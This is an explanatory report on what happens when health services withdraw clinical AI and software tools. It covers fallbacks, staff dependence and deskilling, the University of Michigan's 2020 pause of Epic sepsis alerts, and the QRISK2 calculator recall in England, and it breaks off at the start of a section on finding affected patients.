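# What happens when a health service must suddenly stop using an AI tool

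## Why health AI tools are withdrawn and what a service can fall back on

Hospitals, insurers and health ministries use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to watch patients' records for signs of danger, sort callers by urgency, read scans and write up consultations. Sometimes they have to stop using one at short notice. A *withdrawal* means stopping the use of a deployed tool, temporarily or permanently, no matter who decides it. The *fallback* is how the work gets done afterwards, whether through an older process, a substitute tool or a reduced service. Whether patients notice a withdrawal depends largely on the fallback, which depends on choices managers made much earlier, when the tool worked and there was little reason to think about losing it.

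### The tools

Risk alerts use a patient's record to calculate the chance of a bad event and notify staff when it passes a threshold. UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system, had several by 2022. In *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022) list models for severe sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), sudden deterioration, falls and opioid abuse. They concede that other algorithms may be running inside larger products without the oversight committee's knowledge.

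Patient triage tools ask people about their symptoms and direct them to a level of care. Image-reading tools mark suspicious findings on scans. *Evolution of radiology staff perspectives during artificial intelligence (AI) implementation* (Togher, Dean and colleagues, 2024) studied one that flagged chest X-rays with possible signs of lung cancer, so that the patient could have a CT scan the same day. England's National Health Service (NHS) relies on such tools more each year. *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (Digital Health News, 2026) reports that they have helped assess more than four million patients and that the government wants them in every NHS trust (a body that runs hospitals) by 2029. The rest are administrative and writing assistants: software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, billing tools, and chatbots for staff.

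The effect of a withdrawal depends on what the tool did. When a service loses a risk alert, nurses still take the same observations and doctors still see the same patients, but without the warning. If the tool drafted or drew something, staff have to do that work themselves the same day.

### Why they go

Some tools are withdrawn because they perform badly. Baptist Health South Florida dropped an AI "care navigator" that fewer than 100 patients a month used. In 90% of cases it sent people towards urgent or emergency care when more suitable care was available, an executive there said in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25*. *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nebraska Medicine ended a trial of a tool for its cancer registry when accuracy peaked near 80%.

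A tool can also get worse without any change to its code. This can happen through *dataset shift*, a change in patients or practice that makes current data differ from the data a model was built on. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists new laboratory equipment, new coding habits and a different mix of patients among the causes. It gives the COVID-19 pandemic as the starkest example; the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in 2020. It is unclear how often tools degrade this way in medicine. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a test of 128 pairings of models and datasets from several fields, in which performance degraded in 91% of pairings, but cautions that this figure does not predict what share of pathology tools will degrade.

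If the product itself is faulty, the manufacturer or a regulator may begin a *recall* to correct or remove it where it is already in use. Fixing the software doesn't help people it has already assessed wrongly, so the service may also need a *look-back*, a review of past patients whose care the faulty outputs may have affected.

Health services also lose AI tools for reasons unrelated to quality. Behold.ai, a British supplier of lung cancer software to several NHS organisations, went into administration (a form of insolvency) after winning no contracts under a £21 million government fund for AI diagnostics, according to Digital Health News' *Digital health startup Behold.ai enters administration*. Babylon, whose services in Rwanda and England relied mainly on human staff, also collapsed. Governments can order a product's removal, and in 2026 the US health department removed Claude, Anthropic's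 language model. City of Hope, a Californian cancer centre, stopped using a commercial documentation tool because of privacy and security concerns and built its own.

Cost and redundancy probably explain many of the less publicized withdrawals. Epic, whose electronic record system many American hospitals use, keeps adding AI functions, and HFMA's *Why hospitals and health systems are trimming vendors from their AI roster* (2026) describes hospitals using these in place of a separate vendor. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) reports the same pattern, and also describes tools that patients ignored. UW Health retired a model that predicted crowded days in an emergency department because the department had hired enough doctors that it no longer needed to call in extra ones.

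*Re-conceptualizing implementation outcomes of health innovations as modes or attributes*, a synthesis of research on how health services adopt and abandon practices, sorts abandonment into disenchantment and substitution. A hospital whose vendor has gone bankrupt fits neither category, because it still wants the tool and has nothing better to replace it. This makes forced withdrawals harder than the other two kinds.

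The amount of warning varies widely. In *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation*, Yeow, Cleland and colleagues (2026) followed the planned retirement of a staff chatbot at a government hospital of about 2,000 beds in Southeast Asia. The hospital launched the chatbot in December 2023 for looking up guidelines, drug information and, most of all, duty rosters. Around July 2024 it moved the rosters to a new app, which could not connect to the chatbot for technical and regulatory reasons, and many regular users switched to the app. At the end of the first year, the project team weighed the low use against licence, hosting and support costs and recommended closure. The hospital moved users to systems it already had and shut the chatbot down on 28 February 2025. This was *decommissioning*, the planned, permanent retirement of a tool, including its data, records and connections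 to other systems.

Monument Health, which operates in South Dakota and Wyoming, had no time to prepare before it blocked OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. It acted after discovering that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) reports that the chief information officer then faced objections. Clinicians can start using such a service on their own, and 952,008 in the United States asked OpenEvidence questions between January 2024 and June 2026. A hospital may therefore have to withdraw a tool it never bought, with no contract to invoke and no list of who was relying on it.

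### Three fallbacks

Each kind of fallback needs preparation, and the needs differ more than the word suggests.

| Fallback | Staff and skill | Data access | Authority to decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older process | Enough people to cover the hours the tool saved, in recent practice | Source records that people can read without the tool | Someone who can call in or move staff |
| Substitute tool | A technical team to connect and test it; users who know it | Patient data in a format the new tool accepts | Someone who can approve it quickly |
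| Reduced service | Clinicians able to judge who can safely wait | A list of everyone partway through the process | Someone senior enough to accept longer waits |

Radiotherapy in England illustrates the first row. Before treatment, a specialist outlines the tumour and nearby organs on a scan so that the radiation hits the tumour and spares the organs. This contouring can take up to two hours, according to the Society of Radiographers (SoR, 2025), and AI software speeds it up. In March 2025 the government's plan to cut funding for the software became public. Departments knew how to contour by hand but were short of staff time. The Royal College of Radiologists (RCR, 2025) reported a 15% shortfall of clinical oncologists, and an audit in which the software cut the time from scan to finished plan by up to nine days. Only 38% of patients starting radiotherapy in 2024 did so within two months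 of an urgent referral, against a target of 85%. When a service is already that far behind, going back to an older process it lacks the staff time to run reduces the service within weeks.

Switching to a substitute tool was the easiest option for the chatbot's users because the replacements were already running. When no replacement is running, testing one takes time. UW Health requires evidence that any predictive model works on the hospital's own data before adopting it. *High Time for Pathology AI* calls for an impact assessment, and new validation where warranted, after even a change of scanner or tissue stain. A hospital that hasn't tested a substitute in advance must therefore choose between using one untested and waiting for the tests.

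A service can base its fallback for data on the *downtime procedure*, the written instructions for working while a computer system is unavailable. Parkview Health, in the United States, has gone further and keeps a read-only copy of its patient records outside its own network, synchronised in near real time, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Parkview Health launches AI-powered backup system for patient records* describes. The copy gives staff the records they need to work by hand, but the service still needs enough staff to do that work.

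Authority over AI tools gets too little attention. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from Duke University's health policy institute, find that often no one is clearly accountable for an individual tool. They want every hospital to keep a searchable inventory of its clinical AI tools, name a person accountable for each, and have plans for pausing or decommissioning a tool in an emergency. Health technology leaders told Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, that they now design a tool's off switch before launch. The *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* urges public health agencies to set the thresholds for suspension in advance. Someone must also decide who will take over the tool's work as soon as it is switched off.

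When the problem lies with the supplier, authority must also be backed by a contract. An *exit plan* is an agreed plan for ending a supply contract while keeping the service running. *Escrow* is a deposit of software or other material with a third party, who releases it to the customer if the supplier fails.

### How dependence builds up

On the day an AI tool goes live, the old way of working is still in place, with the same staff in the same posts. The fallback is at its best then, and ordinary management decisions gradually weaken it.

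Part of the reason a hospital may struggle to return to an older process is financial. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, point out that saving staff time saves money only if the hospital changes something it pays for, such as overtime or staffing, or treats more patients. Three Taiwanese hospitals in their review saved an estimated 474 to 981 hours a month with an AI tool for nursing handovers, at a running cost of under $2,500 a month. If the hospitals left those hours free, nurses could go back to writing handovers themselves immediately. But to make the saving appear in the budget, a hospital has to cut posts or raise the workload, and either step uses up the hours the older process would need.

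Workload usually rises without anyone deciding to raise it, because demand grows to fit the new capacity. Clive Peedell, a cancer specialist in the north of England, told The Guardian's *‘Ridiculous’ cuts to AI cancer tech funding in England could cost lives* that his department had seen a big increase in cases and was coping because of the contouring software. The charity Radiotherapy UK said in the same article that the previous government had announced three years of funding, and that staff had understood they could start or carry on using the tool. Both wanted the money restored, so their predictions of harm deserve some caution, but their account of how a department comes to depend on the tool is plausible without those predictions.

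A service's records also come to depend on the vendor's system as staff build their templates in it, connect other software to it and stop keeping the spreadsheet it replaced. Wang and Wang found concerns about lock-in and an unstable vendor market in an English evaluation of note-writing software. They recommend that hospitals settle export formats, termination rights, record retention and a transition budget before they need them.

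Few organisations review their AI tools after launch. Montefiore Health System in New York has launched more than 80 AI tools and has nearly 100 more on the way. Its chief data officer said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems mastering subtraction in the AI era* that "we're really good at addition, but not good at subtraction". DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) describes committees that scrutinise a tool closely when it arrives but have much less to say about it eighteen months later.

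### What happens to skill

*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through lack of practice after a tool takes over the task. People often confuse it with *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a tool's output without enough checking. A radiologist who accepts a wrong AI reading may still be perfectly able to read the image unaided, and switching the software off removes that source of error. A deskilled radiologist may do well for years with the software on, and the loss shows when it is switched off. Some of the more direct evidence of deskilling comes from Polish endoscopists who worked without AI after getting used to it.

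A trainee who has only worked with the software may never have learned to do the task without it. A refresher course would not help such a trainee, so the hospital has to teach the task from the beginning, possibly with teachers who are out of practice themselves.

Hospitals are adding safeguards for physicians' skills and independent judgement, Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*. Banner Health vets AI tools before they reach trainees, according to Dyrda (2026) in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*. The Brooklyn Hospital Center goes further by requiring staff to be able to do a task without AI before they may use a tool for it, as distilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule* describes. This rule guards against trainees never learning a skill, but it does little about skills that fade later unless the hospital tests staff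 again.

### The thin record

Withdrawals are poorly documented, and hardly anyone measures what happens to patients afterwards. Wang and Wang searched for evidence on AI in hospital administration and workflow and collected reports on 12 deployments. They found direct evidence of permanent withdrawal for only one, the Southeast Asian chatbot. Their search was not exhaustive and their main count left out tools that read medical images, so other cases surely exist. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, also found little mature evidence from systems in routine care.

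Trade-press accounts fill some of the gap, but they lean towards cases where withdrawal caused little disruption. Executives talk readily about a navigator that hardly anybody used. They also use "retired" for tools that never went live, such as a billing tool that FMOL Health in Louisiana cancelled before launch. Accounts of losing a tool that a department had come to depend on would be more instructive, but executives would be less comfortable giving them.

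The closest thing to a proper study of such a loss comes from an NHS trust that withdrew an AI tool for triaging chest X-rays. Packer, Dean and colleagues (2026) surveyed the staff two months later for *Responsible AI Off-Boarding in Radiology*, and 40 of 187 replied. Seventy per cent agreed that AI benefited patients, about the same share as before the tool arrived. Thirty-five per cent reported a logistical burden, up from 26% late in the tool's use but well below the 52% soon after its introduction. Some staff missed the tool, while others were relieved it had gone. Only five respondents report on the images; two were disappointed, and one admitted having come to rely on the tool. Five people's opinions cannot show whether reporting slowed down or cancers were missed. Packer and colleagues propose assessment before a withdrawal, a gradual transition and support afterwards, which is sensible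 for a hospital that has notice.

Measuring how a withdrawal affects patients would require figures from before it, and *From Algorithm to Bedside* observes that most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated once in use. Patients are unlikely to supply the missing evidence. Joyce and colleagues note that patients and families are often the first to detect harm in hospitals, but that clinical AI is largely invisible to them. Much of the closest evidence on sudden loss therefore comes from cases with little or no AI: simple statistical models, ordinary software, and services staffed mainly by people.

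## The University of Michigan's pause of its sepsis alerts in 2020

In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan's hospital system switched off the alerts it used to catch sepsis early. The alerts came from the Epic Sepsis Model, a fairly simple statistical model that Epic supplies with its electronic records. Nobody seems to have measured what happened to patients afterwards. But researchers at the university studied the model's scores for tens of thousands of hospital stays, and their results allow a rough estimate of what the hospital lost by switching the alerts off.

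### How the alerts worked

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But the early signs, such as fever and a racing heart, have many other causes, and clinicians often can't be sure a patient has sepsis while the illness is unfolding.

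Older warning systems apply a few fixed rules about measurements such as temperature and pulse. The Epic model, released in 2018, uses penalized logistic regression. The software multiplies each item it takes from the record, such as a vital sign or a laboratory result, by a fixed weight, adds the products and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. When developers fit the weights, the penalty keeps them small, which stops the model from fitting quirks of the original data too closely. Epic used data from 405,000 patient encounters (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The data came from three health care organizations, which did not include Michigan (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*).

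The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 to 20 minutes, and the hospital sets the score that triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but raises more false alarms. Michigan's hospital operations committee chose 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan professor who headed the hospital's committee on clinical AI, explained in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is meant to be a patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis within six hours. An alert could therefore concern a patient with a calculated risk of only 6%, and most alerts would be false even if the model worked as designed.

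### The decision to pause

As COVID-19 patients filled the wards, Michigan's nurses reported that sepsis alerts had risen to levels that, in Singh's words, "felt untenable". The hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021). *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter that Singh co-wrote, attributes the decision to the hospital's clinical AI governing committee. The hospital was probably able to act within weeks because this committee already had authority over the model and the nurses' complaints reached it.

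The hospital silenced the model but did not shut it down, although Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee decommissioned it. The software went on scoring adult inpatients, and Kamran and colleagues later analysed scores running to December 2020. Leaving the software running made the pause easy to reverse. By 2024 Michigan was using the same model's alerts again, until a new version replaced it that November, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Unlike a recall, the pause left hundreds of other hospitals free to go on using the product.

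Neither the letter nor the 24-hospital study describes how Michigan screened adults for sepsis while the alerts were off. Children had a separate arrangement by that August. Epic's *Diagnosing Pediatric Sepsis Within Two Minutes* (2020) describes phone notifications that prompted nurses to screen for sepsis themselves. For adults, the fallback was at least the ordinary judgement of nurses and doctors, which they had been using alongside the model all along.

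A study by Kamran and colleagues of 3,766 Michigan hospital stays with sepsis between 2018 and 2020 gives some evidence of how good that judgement was. In 85% of the stays, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used in diagnosing sepsis) before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. Clinicians may have placed some of these orders for other reasons, and an alert may have prompted a few.

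### Had the model stopped working?

Wong and colleagues' study of 24 hospitals in four US health systems, including Michigan's, shows that the nurses were right about the volume of alerts. It applies a threshold of 6 and a limit of one alert per patient per day throughout.

| Week, relative to each system's first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
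| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. At the earlier rate per patient, 6,634 patients would have triggered about 620 alerts a day, less than half the actual number.

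Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which partly explains why a larger share of patients triggered alerts. Sending low-risk patients home raises that share, but it can't raise the number of alerts. In the first week after the first case, the share rose and the number stayed flat, as expected from cancellations alone. From the second week the number rose too, so the hospitals must have had more patients with high scores than before.

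Finlayson and colleagues blame dataset shift. They say the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the weights Epic had fitted years earlier no longer suited the hospital's patients. Suppose, for example, that 100 patients a week arrive with a fever and fast breathing, and 10 of them develop bacterial sepsis. A model built on such patients gives each a risk of 10%, which is above the alert threshold, so it sends 100 alerts and 10 are right. Then a new virus brings in another 100 patients a week with the same signs, of whom only two develop bacterial sepsis. The model now sends 200 alerts and 12 are right. The true risk has dropped to 6%, but the model has not changed and still gives every patient a risk of 10%.

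Suppose instead that 10 of the new patients develop sepsis, as in the first hundred. The model again sends 200 alerts, but this time it is as accurate as before. A nurse on the ward would see the same number of alerts in both cases. Someone has to check how many of the alerted patients turned out to have sepsis to tell the two cases apart.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check this, and write only that dataset shift could have caused the increase. More than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the high scores may have been justified. Singh co-wrote both the confident letter and the more cautious study. A later comparison makes the letter's explanation more plausible. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients, according to the University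 of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital whose patients suddenly become sicker might see a similar decline. Dataset shift is a likely explanation in this case, but nobody has proved it.

Under either explanation, the committee had good reason to pause the alerts. Hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts for bacterial infection, as Wong and colleagues point out, so even a correct alert could have led to the wrong response for a patient with a virus. Staff also had limited capacity to respond.

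Most dataset shift is harder to notice than Michigan's. Finlayson and colleagues give two examples: a routine update to the records system that changes how it defines a variable the model depends on, and a payment rule that rewards hospitals for recording sepsis, so the diagnosis is recorded more often even if sepsis is no more common. Neither would produce a flood of alerts that nurses complain about. They therefore recommend that clinicians report when a model's predictions stop matching their own judgement, and that a committee monitor the model's inputs and outputs.

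### How good the alerts had been

Fourteen months after the pause, Michigan researchers published a test of the model on patients from before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model's score reached the alert threshold in only 843 of those. Across all the stays, the score reached the threshold in 6,971.

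| Measure | What it means | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Area under the curve | The chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.63 |
| Sensitivity | The share of patients with sepsis whom the model flagged | 843 of 2,552, or 33% |
| Positive predictive value | The share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 843 of 6,971, or 12% |

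News reports often misread the first figure as meaning that the model sorted patients correctly 63% of the time. At Michigan's threshold, the model classified roughly 80% of hospital stays correctly, but a model that never sent an alert would have classified 93% correctly. Because sepsis is rare, overall accuracy is almost useless for judging the model. The 12% figure matters more to a nurse, who would have to assess eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

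Epic's figures for the area under the curve ran from 0.76 to 0.83. Singh attributed the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at about the time they recognised it. Kamran and colleagues tested this explanation on 77,582 hospital stays. The area under the curve was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they used only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also removed every score that came after a clinician's first test or treatment. The model seems to have based its warnings on signs in the record that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

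Epic disputed the validation. It told Jercich that the researchers had tested a hypothetical setup without the tuning a hospital does before launch, and had picked a low threshold that suits a rapid response team. It recommended a higher threshold for ward doctors and nurses. MedCity News reports in *Popular sepsis prediction model works 'substantially worse' than claimed, researchers find* (2021) that Epic also cited work at the University of Colorado's health system, where the model was more accurate than the warning score in use there.

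The complaint about the threshold is weak. Michigan's threshold was within the range Epic recommended, and raising it would have reduced false alarms but missed even more sepsis cases than the 67% the model already missed. The area under the curve doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, though local tuning might have improved it. Epic's best argument was that real-time alerts would probably have found the patients whom staff had overlooked. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 183 had not received timely antibiotics.

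### What the pause could have cost

Those 183 patients are the best available basis for estimating what a hospital loses by switching the alerts off. There was one such patient for every 210 hospital stays, or about four a week during the validation. They made up one in every 38 patients the model flagged.

The loss would reach 183 patients only if staff had acted on every alert, and they often don't. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a major health system where staff acknowledged 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. At that rate, the alerts would have helped 24 of the 183, or one in 1,600 hospital stays. The number could be lower still, because staff may not act on every alert they acknowledge.

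For a rough estimate of deaths, suppose that 10% of these patients would die with prompt treatment and that each hour of delay raises the death rate by 4%, compounding. If losing the alert delayed treatment by three hours, and staff would have acted on every alert, there would have been about two extra deaths in ten and a half months. A 12-hour delay would make it about 11. If staff would have acted on 13% of alerts, both estimates fall below two. Clinicians had been slow to treat these patients, so the longer delay may be more realistic for some of them. The 4% figure comes from comparing patients who also differed in ways other than treatment delay.

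But keeping the alerts also had drawbacks. In the validation, 6,128 flagged patients did not have sepsis. Andrew Wong, who led both the validation and the 24-hospital study, told MedCity News that alert fatigue dilutes the importance of other alerts and contributes to burnout. Anand Habib, a physician in San Francisco, described a patient with a lung disease whose breathlessness and rapid pulse set off the warning two or three times a day, leaving nurses to wonder whether they were failing the patient. The pause may well have done more good than harm during the pandemic, when each patient generated more alerts and staff had less time to spare.

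No published study appears to have followed sepsis care after a hospital switched its alerts off, at Michigan or anywhere else. Researchers had opportunities to do this: STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that hospitals turned off the Epic alerts because there were so many. Michigan was particularly well placed for such a study because the silent scores identify the patients who would have triggered an alert during the pause. Researchers could compare how quickly those patients and similar patients before the pause received antibiotics, although the pandemic would make the comparison less reliable.

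### Removing a better alert

The estimate for Michigan is low because the model added little to what clinicians already noticed. Other hospitals have benefited more from sepsis alerts, sometimes from the same model, and would lose more by stopping them.

MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomized trial of the Epic model in its emergency department before Epic revised it. Patients received either standard care or care with an added warning in their record and an automatic notice to a pharmacist. Among 598 patients with sepsis, the median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours without, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. Patients in the warning group also spent more days alive and out of hospital in the following four weeks, 24.1 compared with 22.5. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's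 director of nursing discusses new research*, the director said MetroHealth ended the trial early and turned the warnings on for everyone, and gave much of the credit to MetroHealth's team workflow. Trials that stop early because the results look good tend to exaggerate the benefit. Removing the model there would also stop the automatic notices to pharmacists, unless the hospital found another way to trigger them.

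*Electronic health record-based clinical decision support alert for severe sepsis* (Downing, Rolnick and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomized trial at Stanford that tested a simpler, rule-based alert and found no difference in antibiotics or deaths. The comparison groups in these two trials are the closest thing to direct evidence about going without an alert, because they were treated in the same hospital and at the same time as the alert groups. But the staff treating them had not grown used to an alert and then lost it. If clinicians come to rely on an alert, care could be worse after it is withdrawn than it was before the tool arrived.

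The most striking results come from newer systems and weaker study designs. COMPOSER, a deep-learning model (a neural network with many layers), alerts nurses in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared the 705 days before its launch with the 145 days after. In the later period, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% the researchers expected without the model. They estimated the difference at 22 lives over five months. If switching COMPOSER off reversed that gain, four or five more patients would die each month.

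The death rate fell by about 0.8 percentage points from 10.3% before the launch. The rest of the estimated benefit depends on a statistical forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. The improvement was significant at only one of the two departments, and the researchers acknowledge that a launch can by itself make staff more attentive for a while. It is still plausible that the alerts helped. Each nurse received fewer than two a month, and in more than half of cases nurses chose the response that they would notify a doctor immediately. Those patients got antibiotics sooner.

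COMPOSER also has a safeguard relevant to Michigan's problem. When a patient's data differ too much from its training data, the software labels the case indeterminate and gives no prediction. In a sudden epidemic, a tool built this way might stop giving predictions for the unfamiliar patients. That would spare nurses the alerts, but it would also partly withdraw the tool without any committee having decided to, and staff would need to know.

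The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals. Among patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they had antibiotics, fewer died and organ damage was less severe when a clinician confirmed the alert. The study was not randomized, and some of the difference could be because the clinicians who confirmed alerts were less busy that day or the cases were more obvious. The model had also flagged everyone in the comparison, so the study measures the value of responding to an alert. It does not show how patients would fare in a hospital without TREWS, where clinicians would find some of them anyway.

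*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pools 18 studies of many different alerts and finds a 19% lower risk of death in hospitals that had one. If withdrawing an alert reversed this effect, sepsis deaths would rise by nearly a quarter. This average is not a reliable guide to any particular hospital, because the Stanford and San Diego results are so far apart.

### The revised model and its rivals

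Epic released a second version of its model in November 2022. It replaces the single weighted sum with a large set of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Hospitals can also train it on their own patients' data. By August 2025, organizations running 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organizations still had the original.

Wong and colleagues' 2026 evaluation followed 227,091 hospital encounters at Michigan and three other health systems. The new version's area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, with the lowest result at Michigan, and it beat the old version at every site. When the threshold at Michigan was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% of flagged patients had sepsis. That is hardly better than the 12% in the earlier validation, but the old model had caught only a third of cases. The two studies used somewhat different definitions of sepsis.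 The evaluation excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

The timing of the alerts matters most to a hospital considering a withdrawal. At Michigan, the new version's correct warnings came a median of seven hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, while the original's warnings had mostly come after clinicians acted. A hospital that switched off the new version would therefore lose warning time, and the calculation based on 183 patients would no longer be a good guide.

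The new version still gives many false alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran it silently at the Tufts hospitals in the Boston area, without training it on local patients. When they used each patient's highest score, it had an area under the curve of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for every true one. When they evaluated every score separately, which is closer to how clinicians encounter the alerts, the area under the curve was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues suggest muting repeat alerts for eight hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated that, the area under the curve fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later true ones.

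It is still unclear whether the revised model saves lives. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 before-and-after study at a single health system, reports that 1.21% of inpatients died once clinicians could see Epic's scores, against an expected 1.82%, which is a third fewer deaths from all causes. In Wong and colleagues' four systems, patients with sepsis accounted for just under half of hospital deaths. If the proportion was similar here, the alerts would have had to prevent nearly three quarters of deaths among patients with sepsis to explain the whole drop. That is hard to believe, so something else probably changed as well.

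Hospitals dissatisfied with Epic's model now have alternatives to consider. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* (2024) describes the Sepsis ImmunoScore, the first AI sepsis tool authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). STAT reports that Bayesian Health, a company with origins at Johns Hopkins, announced clearance for its own tool in May 2026, and that another team is using large language models to search clinical notes for signs of sepsis. Suchi Saria, who co-wrote the 2021 letter on dataset shift, signed it as a member of Bayesian Health, so the letter's criticism of Epic's model came partly from a competitor.

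Michigan managed without the alerts in 2020, but pausing them has since become harder. Running both versions of Epic's model on the same patients, without showing alerts to clinicians, would have been the cleanest way to compare them. Wong and colleagues write that this was not feasible because the four health systems, including Michigan, depended on the models for clinical care.

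## Recalls of faulty clinical software: the QRISK2 calculator and AI devices

After the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts, its staff could concentrate on their current patients. English general practitioners (GPs) who lost a heart-risk calculator in May 2016 also had to review past decisions, because the calculator had been giving some patients wrong scores since 2009. GPs had used those scores to help decide who should take statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Another version of the calculator was available straight away, but finding and reassessing the patients took until well into 2017.

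### A correct formula with the wrong data

QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke within ten years. GPs enter details such as age, body mass index, smoking and other conditions (BBC, *Statins alert over IT glitch in heart risk tool*), and the calculator returns the risk as a percentage. It is a statistical formula, not machine learning, and gives each risk factor a fixed weight, like Epic's original sepsis model.

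The score matters most near a treatment threshold. NHS England's letter to GPs about the error, which appears in the medical magazine Pulse's *In full*, gives the thresholds then in use. GPs were to offer statins to people with a risk above 10% if a healthier lifestyle did not help enough. For people with mildly raised blood pressure, the threshold for medication was 20%.

The Phoenix Partnership (TPP) had built QRISK2 into SystmOne, its record system for general practices. SystmOne filled in the calculator from the patient's record, which stores each diagnosis as a code, so the software needed a list of the codes that count as each risk factor. Some codes were already missing from the calculator when TPP added it to SystmOne, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016). Further errors arose in matching the codes QRISK2 used to the different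 set in SystmOne.

If the software did not recognise one of the codes for rheumatoid arthritis, which raises the risk of heart disease, it would calculate the score as if the patient did not have the condition. The result would be slightly too low but believable. Michigan's nurses could see that something had changed because of the surge in alerts, but a GP looking at a score of 9% had no reason to suspect that it should have been 11%. A GP who cleared the form and typed in the details would have got the right score, but few people retype details that a computer has already filled in.

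### Four weeks without the calculator

TPP identified the errors in April 2016, and practices learned the scale of the problem on 29 April. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that, according to GP leaders, pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months before then. The calculator kept running during those months, so each GP had to decide whether to trust it.

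The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, then told practices to stop using the calculator in SystmOne until further notice. Management in Practice's *Computer bug affects patients’ medication doses* (2016) reported the instruction on 12 May. The MHRA also directed TPP to disable the calculator. GPs who tried to open it saw a message referring them to the online version of QRISK2. On 9 June the MHRA (2016) announced that TPP had fixed the problem.

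The website was about as good a fallback as a service can hope for, because it used the same formula, was already running and was familiar to GPs. But GPs had to type in each patient's data themselves, and they could not use the website to search a whole practice's records for people at high risk, as they could with SystmOne.

### Finding the patients

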